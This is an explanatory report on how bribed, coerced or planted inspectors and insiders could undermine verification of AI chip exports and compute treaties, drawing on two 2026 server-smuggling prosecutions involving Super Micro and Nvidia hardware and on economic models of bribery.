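# Corruption of inspectors and insiders in AI compute verification

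## Who verifies AI compute and what they are trusted with

AI compute verification means checking where the chips and servers behind AI systems are and what their owners do with them. "Compute" means both the specialised hardware that trains and runs AI systems and the processing it supplies. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and researchers have drafted treaties that would cap how much compute anyone may use to train a model. Both kinds of rule depend on people to visit the building, read the serial numbers, install the cameras and report what they find. Those people can take a bribe, give in to a threat, or have worked for the other side from the start.

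Most evidence about corrupt inspectors comes from older fields such as arms control, pollution auditing, accounting and anti-doping, because AI has few cases of its own. Two 2026 prosecutions, one involving the server maker Super Micro and one in Taiwan, are based on allegations about inspections of AI servers.

### What a check can establish

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can put verifiable controls on AI hardware more easily than on data or algorithms, because hardware is a physical asset. It also comes from very few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

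An inspector who finds the declared chips in the declared hall has shown only that those chips were there that day. It is far harder to prove that no other chips exist elsewhere. The usual approach is subtraction, which relies on the world's stock of chips being finite, so that every chip inspectors account for shrinks the pool that could be doing something forbidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies the same reasoning to how chips are used. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers test the register, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Subtraction depends on accurate entries, because if an inspector wrongly ticks off a thousand chips, nobody has a reason to look for them.

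In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP). By their figures, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that total in 11.7 days, 100 chips in about 117 days and 16 chips in two years. Partly because 16 chips would take so long, they would let people keep up to that many H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. They call these numbers best guesses. Under similar rules, a single false pass (a report of compliance that the inspector knows, or should know, to be untrue) for a site with 1,000 H100s could cover a forbidden training run every twelve days. They also think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which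 would leave chip records incomplete from the start.

### Four kinds of checker

Compliance staff at the companies that make and sell the hardware are the closest to it. They screen buyers, keep the sales records and sometimes visit a customer's site. Scher and colleagues would use several years of manufacturers' and distributors' records to test whether a country has declared all its chips. An employee who falsifies an invoice today could therefore spoil a check that somebody else makes years later.

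Government export inspectors carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used as declared. The inspectors answer to their own government but do much of their work in other countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carries out these checks for AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests an older programme, Blue Lantern, as a model. Under Blue Lantern, the State Department checks commercial arms exports before it grants a licence, before shipment, and after the goods arrive.

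Private auditors could do similar work for a fee. Belfield describes a possible market of third-party auditors who assess the risks of large training runs. He also suggests that auditors of the biggest data centres receive anonymised reports of chip use. In one version, the auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds too late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing, so a dishonest auditor would have little to leak but could still ignore a late response.

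The international bodies are still only proposals. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and expects that building such institutions may take years or decades. Scher and colleagues propose a Coalition Technical Body, with a Director-General and separate divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and handling intelligence. It would answer to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

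All four are verification bodies, which in the rest of this report means organisations that check where compute is or how its owners use it. The inspected party is the company or state whose compute they check. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a verification body's sites, records, equipment or decisions, including database administrators and interpreters as well as inspectors.

### One inspection, from declaration to decision

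Suppose a company declares a hall of 10,000 H100s under the rules of the 2025 draft. Its government has 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above the limit, listing location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where they exist and how the chips are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days. An insider in the records office can alter an entry to match what is actually in the hall. Falsely certifying that chips were destroyed is a less conspicuous method. Broken chips count as working chips until the Coalition Technical Body arranges certification of their destruction, so a signed certificate for 500 chips that nobody destroyed permanently removes all 500 from the count.

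Officials then choose which site to visit, using satellite images, power data, sales records and tips. An insider at this stage can suppress a tip or warn the inspected party. The draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. The host state, where the site is located, has 24 hours to give inspectors access, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles. A warning two days earlier would let the company send trucks out before anyone is watching. The United States or China would get advance notice of a visit to its own territory even without corruption, because the Executive Council must agree by consensus to every challenge inspection. Either country would hear of the proposal before the 24 hours began, and could block it.

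Wasil and colleagues would have visiting inspectors match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, compare total computing power with the agreed limit and look for signs of tampering. Reading 10,000 serial numbers takes a long time, so a team might well check a sample instead. If a tenth of the chips are missing and the team draws 50 serial numbers at random, the chance that all 50 turn up is about half of one percent. If an insider leaks the list beforehand and the company puts those 50 chips in place, all 50 will turn up. A bribed inspector can hide the missing chips without a leaked list, by copying serial numbers from the declaration instead of checking the racks.

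Next the team fits seals and monitors. Scher and Thiergart want security cameras installed after the count, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. The IAEA does this on a large scale, with more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities and over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to agency figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Each IAEA seal has a unique identifier, and inspectors check it on later visits for signs that someone has opened it. A technician who leaves one seal loose, or points a camera slightly away from the loading door, does lasting damage, because honest colleagues will return for months and truthfully report that the seal is intact.

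Analysts compare the logs, the footage and the power readings, and may rerun some of the declared workloads to see whether the results agree. A corrupt analyst can discard the one reading that does not fit. Analysts also hold the material most worth leaking, and leaks give the inspected party a real reason to refuse access. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the UN Special Commission in Iraq partly because he was concerned that its inspections would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. A government can also learn from a leak which of its citizens talked to the inspectors.

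The next steps are reporting the findings and deciding how to respond. A supervisor can soften a finding from "200 chips missing" to "minor discrepancies in inventory", or withhold it until the next register makes it outdated. People above the supervisor can read a truthful report and do nothing. Under the 2025 draft, this would be lawful because each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions.

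A corrupt person who chooses the sites, keeps the seals or administers the database can affect every inspection the body carries out, while a corrupt inspector affects only the visits she makes.

### Deceiving an inspector and compromising one

An inspected party has two broad ways to get a clean report it does not deserve. It can deceive an honest inspector, with hidden hardware or doctored logs, or it can compromise the inspector, so that she knowingly serves the inspected party or another outside interest. The resulting reports may be identical, but the two problems need different remedies. Better instruments, larger samples and surprise visits help an honest inspector detect deception, but a compromised inspector can misreport what the instruments show and reveal the date of a surprise visit. Discovering a bribe also casts doubt on more reports than discovering a trick, because the verification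 body must then question everything that inspector ever signed rather than a single report.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. An inspector might accept a weak excuse about a locked room because her hosts are pleasant and she has a flight to catch. She has taken nothing from anyone, but if she should have known better, her report is still a false pass.

Inspectors and other insiders go wrong in several ways, and the words for them are easy to blur:

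- Bribery is a payment or favour in return for a dishonest act. A reseller pays an inspector to sign for racks she never opened.
- A conflict of interest is a private stake that pulls against the job, whether or not anyone acts on it. An auditor owns shares in the company whose data centre he is about to pass.
- Coercion works through threats. A security service tells an inspector that his brother's residence permit depends on the report.
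- Infiltration means that the insider was disloyal before joining. An intelligence service gets one of its officers hired as a camera technician.
- Capture happens to organisations: a regulator comes to serve those it regulates. An export office that recruits mostly from chip companies starts to treat surprise visits as bad manners.

Vetting, which means checking a person's background, finances and loyalties before and during employment, might catch the camera technician. It is very unlikely to detect capture, because every employee involved may have a clean record.

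### What the proposals say about their own staff

The verification proposals of 2024 to 2026 discuss dishonest states much more than disloyal inspectors. Wasil and colleagues review ten verification methods and list ways to evade each. These include concealing unauthorised hardware and doctoring logs during data-centre inspections, concealing manufacturing capacity during inspections of chip factories, and, during inspections of AI developers, concealing code or moving the work to an organisation that has not registered as a developer. All of these are ways to deceive an honest inspector. The paper does not discuss bribed, threatened or planted inspectors, either among the evasion techniques or in the accompanying text. The closest it comes is a concern that a determined adversary might stop employees from contacting the verifying authority. It suggests regular face-to-face interviews as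 a remedy, which depends on the interviewer being loyal. The paper leaves for future work the design of an international agency and exercises in which experts try to defeat the whole system.

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed proposal, which guards against corruption mainly through the rivalry between the United States and China. Inspectors representing each country must be physically present and approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and either side can refuse. The technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to both governments unfiltered, so a corrupt analyst could not easily hide a finding that either government wanted to see.

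This is a good design for a run in a country like Brazil, where a cheater would have to corrupt or fool two hostile delegations. It is weaker for runs in the United States and China, where it matters most. In the United States, the American inspectors represent the inspected party, so the check depends on the Chinese delegation alone, and the reverse is true in China. Challenge inspections have a related problem. The inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of people whom states have approved. Approval keeps out obvious spies, but it also lets the inspected party reject the inspectors it fears and learn whose finances and families to study.

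The draft contains no rules on vetting, bribery, conflicts of interest or rotation (moving inspectors between sites, or out of the job, after a fixed time). The Director-General serves four years, renewable once, and the Executive Council can recall him or her, but inspectors have no term limit. The rules on secrecy are much more detailed. Inspectors may not carry storage devices or data out of a training facility, they must take "absolute care" with sensitive information, and revealing a whistleblower's identity violates the agreement. The authors' commentary adds that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The whistleblower article covers public officials and reports of "evasion of verification", so a colleague could probably use it to report a bribed inspector, either to the technical body that employs them both or through a national channel. Many of these gaps may exist because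 the draft is unfinished, since the authors leave many details to unwritten annexes and staff rules would fit naturally in one.

Belfield also discusses insider threats, but at AI companies. He cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND, and wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which a developer could probably stop criminal hackers or disloyal employees. Harack and colleagues devote an appendix to what they call the "Who watches the watchers?" problem in privacy-preserving evaluations of AI models. They also base their whole analysis on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, none of which is that a verifier has corrupt staff. The four concern decentralised training, fast algorithmic progress, military and intelligence uses of AI, and treaties that cover those secret uses.

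Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert verification will come from well-resourced states, the opponents best able to bribe or threaten people, or plant their own. They report that most of the approaches they survey need years of research before anyone can use them, and that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. A regime that started soon would therefore have to send inspectors, even if monitoring equipment could one day replace trusted people.

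## Two criminal cases over inspections of AI servers

Companies that sell AI servers already inspect some of their customers, and prosecutors in New York and Taiwan say that insiders helped customers cheat those inspections. Both cases involve servers that the Californian company Super Micro (also written Supermicro) built around Nvidia chips. One defendant in the New York case has pleaded guilty. Prosecutors' claims about everyone else in the two cases are allegations.

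### A customer for $2.5 billion of servers

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) describes Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw as a server manufacturer's co-founder, board member and senior vice-president for business development. It describes Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as a general manager in the manufacturer's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun as an outside broker and "fixer". The press release does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro identified itself the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant. The company calls Chang a sales manager, so all three worked on the sales side.

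Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers that were really for customers in China. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved within Super Micro, the group allegedly submitted false records showing Company-1 as the end user.

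Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The indictment mentions Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Sending servers with these chips to China required a Commerce Department licence, and prosecutors say neither the defendants nor the manufacturer ever had one.

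### Replica servers and a "friendly" auditor

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's own compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and undermine the audits. Liaw sat on the board, so the compliance team was opposing one of the company's most senior people.

Prosecutors say the group staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones, where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and the group allegedly reused some of these for an end-use check by the Commerce Department that December. Before that check, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them. Surveillance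 cameras filmed the work. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest*, adds that the group allegedly kept a team on site to set up the dummies and arranged its meals and van transport.

This effort makes sense only if at least some of the inspectors were honest. The press release does not state whether the dummies fooled anybody. They would pass if an inspector only counted boxes and read labels, but fail if anyone tried to switch one on. However, a warehouse may not have the power or cooling to run AI servers, so a buyer who stores them there has an innocent explanation for why they are all off.

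Nonproarchive reports that Chang allegedly arranged for the "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, says the aim was to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be. That would fit with the use of dummies, which might pass in a warehouse but not in a data centre, where a visitor expects machines to be running.

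"Friendly" could mean that the auditor took money or only that he was known to be easygoing. Neither account mentions a payment, and the indictment charges no auditor. An auditor who knew the servers were gone was a compromised inspector, but even one who merely asked no questions may have given a false pass. The more serious problem in either case is that a manager who wanted the sale could allegedly influence who audited it. Assigning auditors at random would have made that harder.

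### One guilty plea and two internal investigations

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He admitted to conspiring to break export controls, smuggling goods out of the United States, defrauding the government and obstructing justice, the Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Prosecutors say he helped stage the dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to the Commerce Department officials who came to inspect them. The judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

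As of October 2026, Liaw had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial, and Chang had not appeared in court. Sun's plea is good evidence about the dummy servers because he handled them himself, but it is much weaker evidence about the friendly auditor because that allegation concerns Chang.

Super Micro says it was a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the defendants had deceived the company, that it had cut ties with them and that it had promoted an acting chief compliance officer. Liaw resigned from the board the day after his arrest. Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, then led an investigation with a law firm and forensic accountants who reported directly to them. In August the company announced that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement did not cover Liaw, who had already left.

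An earlier investigation had also cleared the company. Gerut recounts that in 2024, after Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned and said it could no longer rely on the company's management, the board appointed its newest director as a special committee of one. She examined 11 export transactions, among other matters, and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew that products might be diverted. The company did not mention China when it told investors about the review. According to UDN, the indictment dates the scheme from October 2023, so it would already have been under way during the review. An honest, competent review could still have missed it, since 11 transactions are a small sample and the group was allegedly falsifying the records behind its orders.

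### The September visit in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors Office in Taiwan announced a case against nine people over a smaller set of servers. According to *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* (The Business Times, 2026), they are an Nvidia manager, two senior Super Micro employees and people from four other firms. The Nvidia manager, also surnamed Chang, is not the Steven Chang of the New York case.

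The buyer was Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese server trader. Its owner and general manager allegedly set up a company in Japan in February 2025 to pass smuggled hardware through, then got Flying Tiger onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers by means the indictment does not identify. Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sells only to companies that have passed checks by its own staff and Nvidia's. Because Flying Tiger wanted 130 servers, it also had to pass an in-person audit, which is required for orders of eight or more.

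Flying Tiger claimed it would install the servers in a data centre belonging to Chief Telecom. A project manager there allegedly helped make it look as if Flying Tiger had leased enough space. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which draws on reporting by Digitimes, Flying Tiger produced only a price quotation, not a lease. A senior sales manager at Super Micro had reportedly coached Flying Tiger through the review.

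In September 2025 the Nvidia manager and one of the accused Super Micro employees visited the site with colleagues from the two companies' Taiwan offices, whom the indictment calls "unsuspecting". The two allegedly hid that Flying Tiger had not leased enough space. The Nvidia manager then told executives that the on-site inspection was complete and asked them to approve the order. That message could have been literally true, since a visit had taken place, but if the executives learned nothing more, they were approving the sale without knowing what anyone had seen.

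The colleagues may have had more reason for suspicion than the indictment's word suggests. Tom's Hardware reports that the site was operating but did not have the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 of these servers, and that nobody spoke up. Comparing the order with the available electricity could have exposed the problem, but perhaps the colleagues lacked the training or assumed that someone more senior had already done it.

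A buyer could also avoid an in-person audit without corrupting anyone, by ordering fewer than the threshold of eight servers. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips each, so an order for seven would bring in 56 of Nvidia's B300s, far more than the 16 weaker H100s that the 2025 draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The buyer could place several such orders over time, unless Super Micro counts them together.

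Super Micro sold Flying Tiger all 130 servers, in batches of 2, 64 and 64. Of the 74 that left Taiwan, 16 reportedly went straight to China in January 2026, 50 went through Indonesia and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong. The group reportedly made $21.21 million in profit on them, which would leave plenty of money for paying people to stay silent.

The scheme failed because of the export paperwork for the last 56 servers. The group declared them for export to Japan, learned that it needed a permit for strategic high-tech goods, and applied for one with mock-ups of Super Micro's website that it had pieced together from real parts. Taiwan's Coast Guard seized these servers in May 2026, eight months after the September inspection. By then, more than half of the scheme's servers had already gone.

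### Who could have stopped the sales

| | New York case | Taiwan case |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | Super Micro's auditors, then the US Commerce Department | Staff from the Taiwan offices of Nvidia and Super Micro |
| Accused insiders | Liaw and Steven Chang | An Nvidia manager, two Super Micro managers and a Chief Telecom project manager |
| Who gained from the sale | Super Micro, Nvidia as chip supplier, Company-1 and the brokers | Super Micro, Nvidia, the distributor, Flying Tiger and the other middlemen |
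| Who could have objected | The compliance team, which put shipments on hold | The colleagues on the visit, the executives who approved the order and a Super Micro manager who learned where the servers were going |
| How it came to light | An FBI investigation, whose origin the press release does not explain | The application for a permit to export the last 56 servers |

In both cases, the companies doing the inspecting earned money only if the customer passed. The two companies that sent staff to Chief Telecom both wanted the sale, and each allegedly had a conspirator among the staff it sent, so using two companies was a weaker safeguard than it seems. The Commerce Department did not stand to lose a sale, but it visited Company-1's warehouse in December 2025, seven months after the alleged rush of shipments to China.

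The clearest alleged bribe in either case went to a Super Micro manager. According to Tom's Hardware, he found out where the servers were really going, and the others involved gave him a share of the commissions to keep him quiet. He was outside the original plan and could have stopped it with one email, so his silence would have been valuable to them.

Super Micro also never asked the usual questions about where Flying Tiger's money came from, because Flying Tiger ordered through Albatron Technology, a stock-exchange-listed company that distributes Super Micro's products. Prosecutors say that the money came from a Chinese entity and that the Nvidia manager deliberately concealed this. Using a reputable intermediary can thus lead a seller to skip background checks on the real customer.

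Albatron may have been a victim as well. Prosecutors say that its general manager, a Super Micro manager and the head of a small electronics firm billed the company 39 million Taiwan dollars for installation work that nobody did, and split the money. The head of the electronics firm reportedly turned himself in. He confessed, as did Albatron's general manager, and named other participants in exchange for leniency. People who will cheat an inspection for money may also steal from their employer, and the theft may be easier to find.

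The Keelung prosecutors said the defendants were "fully aware" of the "rigorous" company export procedures they allegedly evaded (Engadget, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). Someone who has sat through many customer reviews knows which documents reviewers read closely and which they only file.

### What Nvidia and Super Micro replied

Nvidia disputes the charges against its manager. *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes a company statement that a thorough investigation found "no indication that our employee knew" of the diversion by people at other firms. The visit to Chief Telecom and the message to headquarters fit both Nvidia's account, in which others deceived an honest inspector, and the prosecutors' account, in which the inspector was compromised. The court will have to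 decide what he knew.

He faces up to five years in prison for forgery and breach of trust. Taiwan was prosecuting suspected smugglers under laws like these, rather than for export offences, because it had not yet brought its export controls into line with those of the United States. The victim of a breach of trust is ordinarily the employer, but this employer told Taiwanese political officials that its manager should not be under investigation. The officials replied that they had no role in the proceedings. The case was before a district court in November 2026.

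Nvidia's own sales policy gives its defence some support. When Bloomberg asked about approved buyers that allegedly lacked data-centre space and then diverted the hardware, the company said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America and no "red flag". An employee who shared this view might honestly have passed a half-empty hall. The visit would then be nearly worthless as a check, because a smuggler's customer would also be likely to have an empty hall.

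Super Micro, which had earlier put four employees on leave, said that it was cooperating with Taiwan's investigation, was not a target of it and had "zero tolerance" for lawbreaking. After the May seizure, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia was "rigorous" in explaining the rules to its partners and that Super Micro needed to do better. Super Micro replied that its policies were in line with those of companies like Nvidia and called for industry-wide solutions.

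### Three dozen people and a block list

*Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation that The Business Times republished in December 2026, found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its global trade compliance team. Using job listings and LinkedIn profiles, the newspaper roughly estimated that Nvidia has spent more since 2022 on lobbying in Washington than on expanding the team.

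Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them, and to undergo in-person inspections. Three dozen people could hardly make all those visits on top of their other work. At Chief Telecom, the visitors came from the Taiwan offices, and a sales manager reported back to headquarters.

Nvidia described its checks much more confidently in spring 2025, when four of its executives briefed Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They told him that Nvidia checked whether customers had the power to run the chips they bought, where they were incorporated, who backed them and whether they had Chinese owners. Allen, who took notes, recalled that "they claimed to have a compliance regime that made smuggling impossible". The Taiwan indictment alleges that a few months later a buyer fell short on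 both power and backers but still got its servers.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, suggest that the rest of the firm did not always follow its compliance decisions. In June 2025 a Commerce Department official and the Singapore police questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, about whether she had sent AI hardware to China that was supposed to go to Malaysia. Nvidia says that by that summer it had put Megaspeed on a block list of firms it would not do business with. Yet shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over roughly the next eight months. Much of Nvidia's hardware reaches customers through server makers, so a block list works only if those companies follow it too. But the New York Times concludes that Nvidia itself at times flouted the list.

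A chief executive in a relationship with a customer under investigation has an obvious conflict of interest, even without any disloyalty, and few people in a compliance team would feel free to raise it.

Nvidia also tried to count what Megaspeed had bought. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia's search in 2025 failed to locate about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in separate warehouses, but would not say how many servers it saw or when Megaspeed would install them. The explanation may be true, but to accept it, outsiders have to trust a seller's count of equipment in a warehouse, and the group in the New York case allegedly used a warehouse to display its dummy servers.

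Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who oversees compliance, called the Commerce Department official in charge of chip export controls to ask about Alice Huang's detention. Bloomberg has reported that the call ultimately led the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to pause its investigation and hand the matter to the Justice Department by the end of 2025. The two agencies usually work together on such cases. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called.

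On 30 November 2026, after questions from the New York Times, Nvidia announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of national security, and begin requiring buyers outside the United States to run software that identifies where their AI servers are. How useful the new officers are will depend on whether they can refuse a sale that the chief executive or the sales staff want. At Super Micro, the compliance team could put shipments on hold, but two managers could allegedly get the holds removed.

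The location software is more promising because it would track the servers themselves. A replica with a real serial number on its case would send no signal, and the 74 servers that left Taiwan would have reported a move or stopped sending a signal, assuming nobody found a way to fake their location. Somebody at Nvidia would then have to act on the warning. Nvidia had already decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, but the hardware kept arriving.

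## When taking a bribe pays

Economists often model an official who is offered a bribe as weighing the money against the chance and consequences of getting caught. The standard version of this model goes back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). It gives a rough minimum price for a false pass on AI servers, and that price is low compared with what smugglers can earn.

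### The largest bribe an inspector would refuse

Suppose someone offers an inspector a bribe b, and her employer has a probability p of catching her if she takes it. If caught, she suffers a penalty F, which covers fines, legal costs and the money value to her of avoiding prison. She also loses R, the present value of what her job would have paid above her next best job. Suppose she keeps the bribe either way, perhaps because a cousin abroad is holding it. Taking the bribe then gains her b and costs her p(F + R) on average. If she cares only about money, she refuses when

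b ≤ p(F + R)

Suppose p is 10%, F is $1 million and R is $500,000. R would be that large if her job paid about $65,000 a year more than the alternative for ten years, discounted at 5%. She would refuse any bribe up to 0.10 × $1.5 million, or $150,000.

The group in the Taiwan case reportedly made a profit of $21.21 million on its first 74 servers, and $150,000 is about 0.7% of that. The profit is probably in US dollars, because Tom's Hardware gives it in dollars but specifies Taiwanese dollars for another sum in the same article. The profit per server is also more plausible in US dollars, at about $287,000. If the figure were in Taiwanese dollars, the group would have made roughly US$9,000 per server, a thin margin for smuggling such expensive machines.

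If the group had offered an inspector 10% of its profit, or $2.12 million, the bribe would have exceeded F + R by about $620,000. She would have gained by taking it even if she were certain to get caught.

This result depends on her keeping the money. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, presents the Becker and Stigler model with the opposite assumption, that an official who gets caught loses the bribe. With the penalty F added to his version, the inspector refuses when b ≤ p(F + R)/(1 − p). The two assumptions give very different answers once detection is likely:

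| Chance of getting caught | Largest bribe refused if she keeps it | Largest bribe refused if she loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150,000 | $167,000 |
| 25% | $375,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $750,000 | $1.5 million |
| 90% | $1.35 million | $13.5 million |
| 100% | $1.5 million | Any amount |

If the authorities always recovered the money, a 59% chance of detection would be enough to deter the $2.12 million bribe. At a 10% chance, recovering it makes almost no difference.

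### Pay and the chance of punishment

Becker and Stigler's remedy is to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose. This would be extremely expensive for AI servers. To make a $2.12 million bribe unattractive at a 10% chance of detection, F + R would have to be $21.2 million, as much as the group's whole profit.

They also suggested recovering the cost by selling the job. An inspector would pay an entry fee equal to her extra future pay, so she would earn only the market wage overall but would still lose the extra pay if she lost the job. In theory, the employer could then save money by auditing almost nobody. Olken points out that high entry fees would tempt the state to fire people without cause. Few honest candidates could raise millions of dollars for a fee, and anyone who lent them the money would have leverage over them.

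There is some evidence that higher pay reduces corruption, but only in combination with monitoring. In a study covered in Olken's lecture, Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared the prices that Buenos Aires hospitals paid for identical supplies during a corruption crackdown that began in 1996. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were still 9.7% below their original level in the next seven months, when it was weaker. Hospitals with better-paid procurement officers paid significantly lower prices only in the second period. This roughly fits the inequality, in which R matters only in proportion to p. In the first period, monitoring may have been intense enough to keep even badly paid officers honest.

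The p in the inequality is the chance of punishment, which can be much lower than the chance of an audit. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% and told the villages in advance. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly bad paperwork rather than proof of theft. An inspector who deliberately skipped a locked room and claimed to have overlooked it would be similarly hard to punish.

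Corrupt colleagues also lower p, since they are unlikely to report anyone. Olken illustrates this by assuming that the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest. If an inspector who is caught loses only the bribe and an R of $500,000, she would refuse any bribe below $4.5 million when a tenth of her colleagues are corrupt, but accept anything above about $56,000 when nine-tenths are. A verification body that starts out corrupt could therefore stay corrupt under pay and rules that would prevent corruption in one that starts out honest.

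### What a smuggler can afford

A smuggler and an inspector can make a deal whenever a false pass is worth more to the smuggler than the smallest bribe the inspector would accept. Doubling the penalty in the worked example to $2 million would raise that minimum from $150,000 to $250,000, but a smuggler expecting $21 million would still pay it.

Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, analysed this problem for an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution. According to the summary in *VI. Incentive Payments for Civil Servants* (2013), small increases in the inspector's reward or penalty may only increase the bribe. A large enough increase stops corruption because the inspector then demands more than the factory will pay. Mookherjee and Png also found that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution, probably because the inspector searches partly in the hope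 of finding something worth a bribe, and searches less when bribes are less profitable. They still concluded that society should wipe out corruption, because bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors.

Black-market prices suggest that smugglers could afford large bribes. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying a New York Post report, says that Chinese influencers who claim to have Nvidia's B300 servers offer them for up to $3 million each, compared with about $550,000 in the United States. The $150,000 in the worked example would be about 6% of that $2.45 million gap. However, $3 million is the top asking price in these online offers, and actual sale prices may be much lower. In the Taiwan case, the reported profit per server was only about an eighth of the gap, perhaps because middlemen took a share or the group sold at wholesale prices.

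A smuggler also has no reason to pay more for a false pass than his cheapest alternative would cost. He could try to fool an honest inspector with dummy servers, or split his order to stay below the size that triggers a visit. According to 24 Chasa, some criminals steal AI servers instead of buying them, posing as truck drivers to collect them from warehouses. Actual bribes might therefore be far below 10% of the profit, which would make pay and penalties more useful than the worked example suggests.

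Making each false pass worth less would also limit bribes. At $287,000 per server, a pass covering two servers would be worth about $574,000 to the smuggler, and one covering all 130 would be worth about $37 million. Inspecting small batches separately would cost more and delay honest buyers, but a smuggler would have to get through many inspections.

### Collusion, rewards and hidden incentives

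The inspector in Becker and Stigler's model decides alone, but later economists paid more attention to the bargain between the inspector and the person she inspects. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions within an organisation can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication. A bribed inspector may therefore not look for missing chips at all, which is safer for her than finding 200 and leaving them out of the report.

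One response is to pay inspectors a bonus for reporting violations, so that a briber has to outbid the bonus. This can be cheap, because if it works, few people cheat and the employer rarely has to pay. But if the employer detects false reports only some of the time, as in *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang 2018), a large enough bonus would lead the inspector to report a violation whether or not there was one. This would be especially dangerous in a treaty between rival states, which a false accusation could end.

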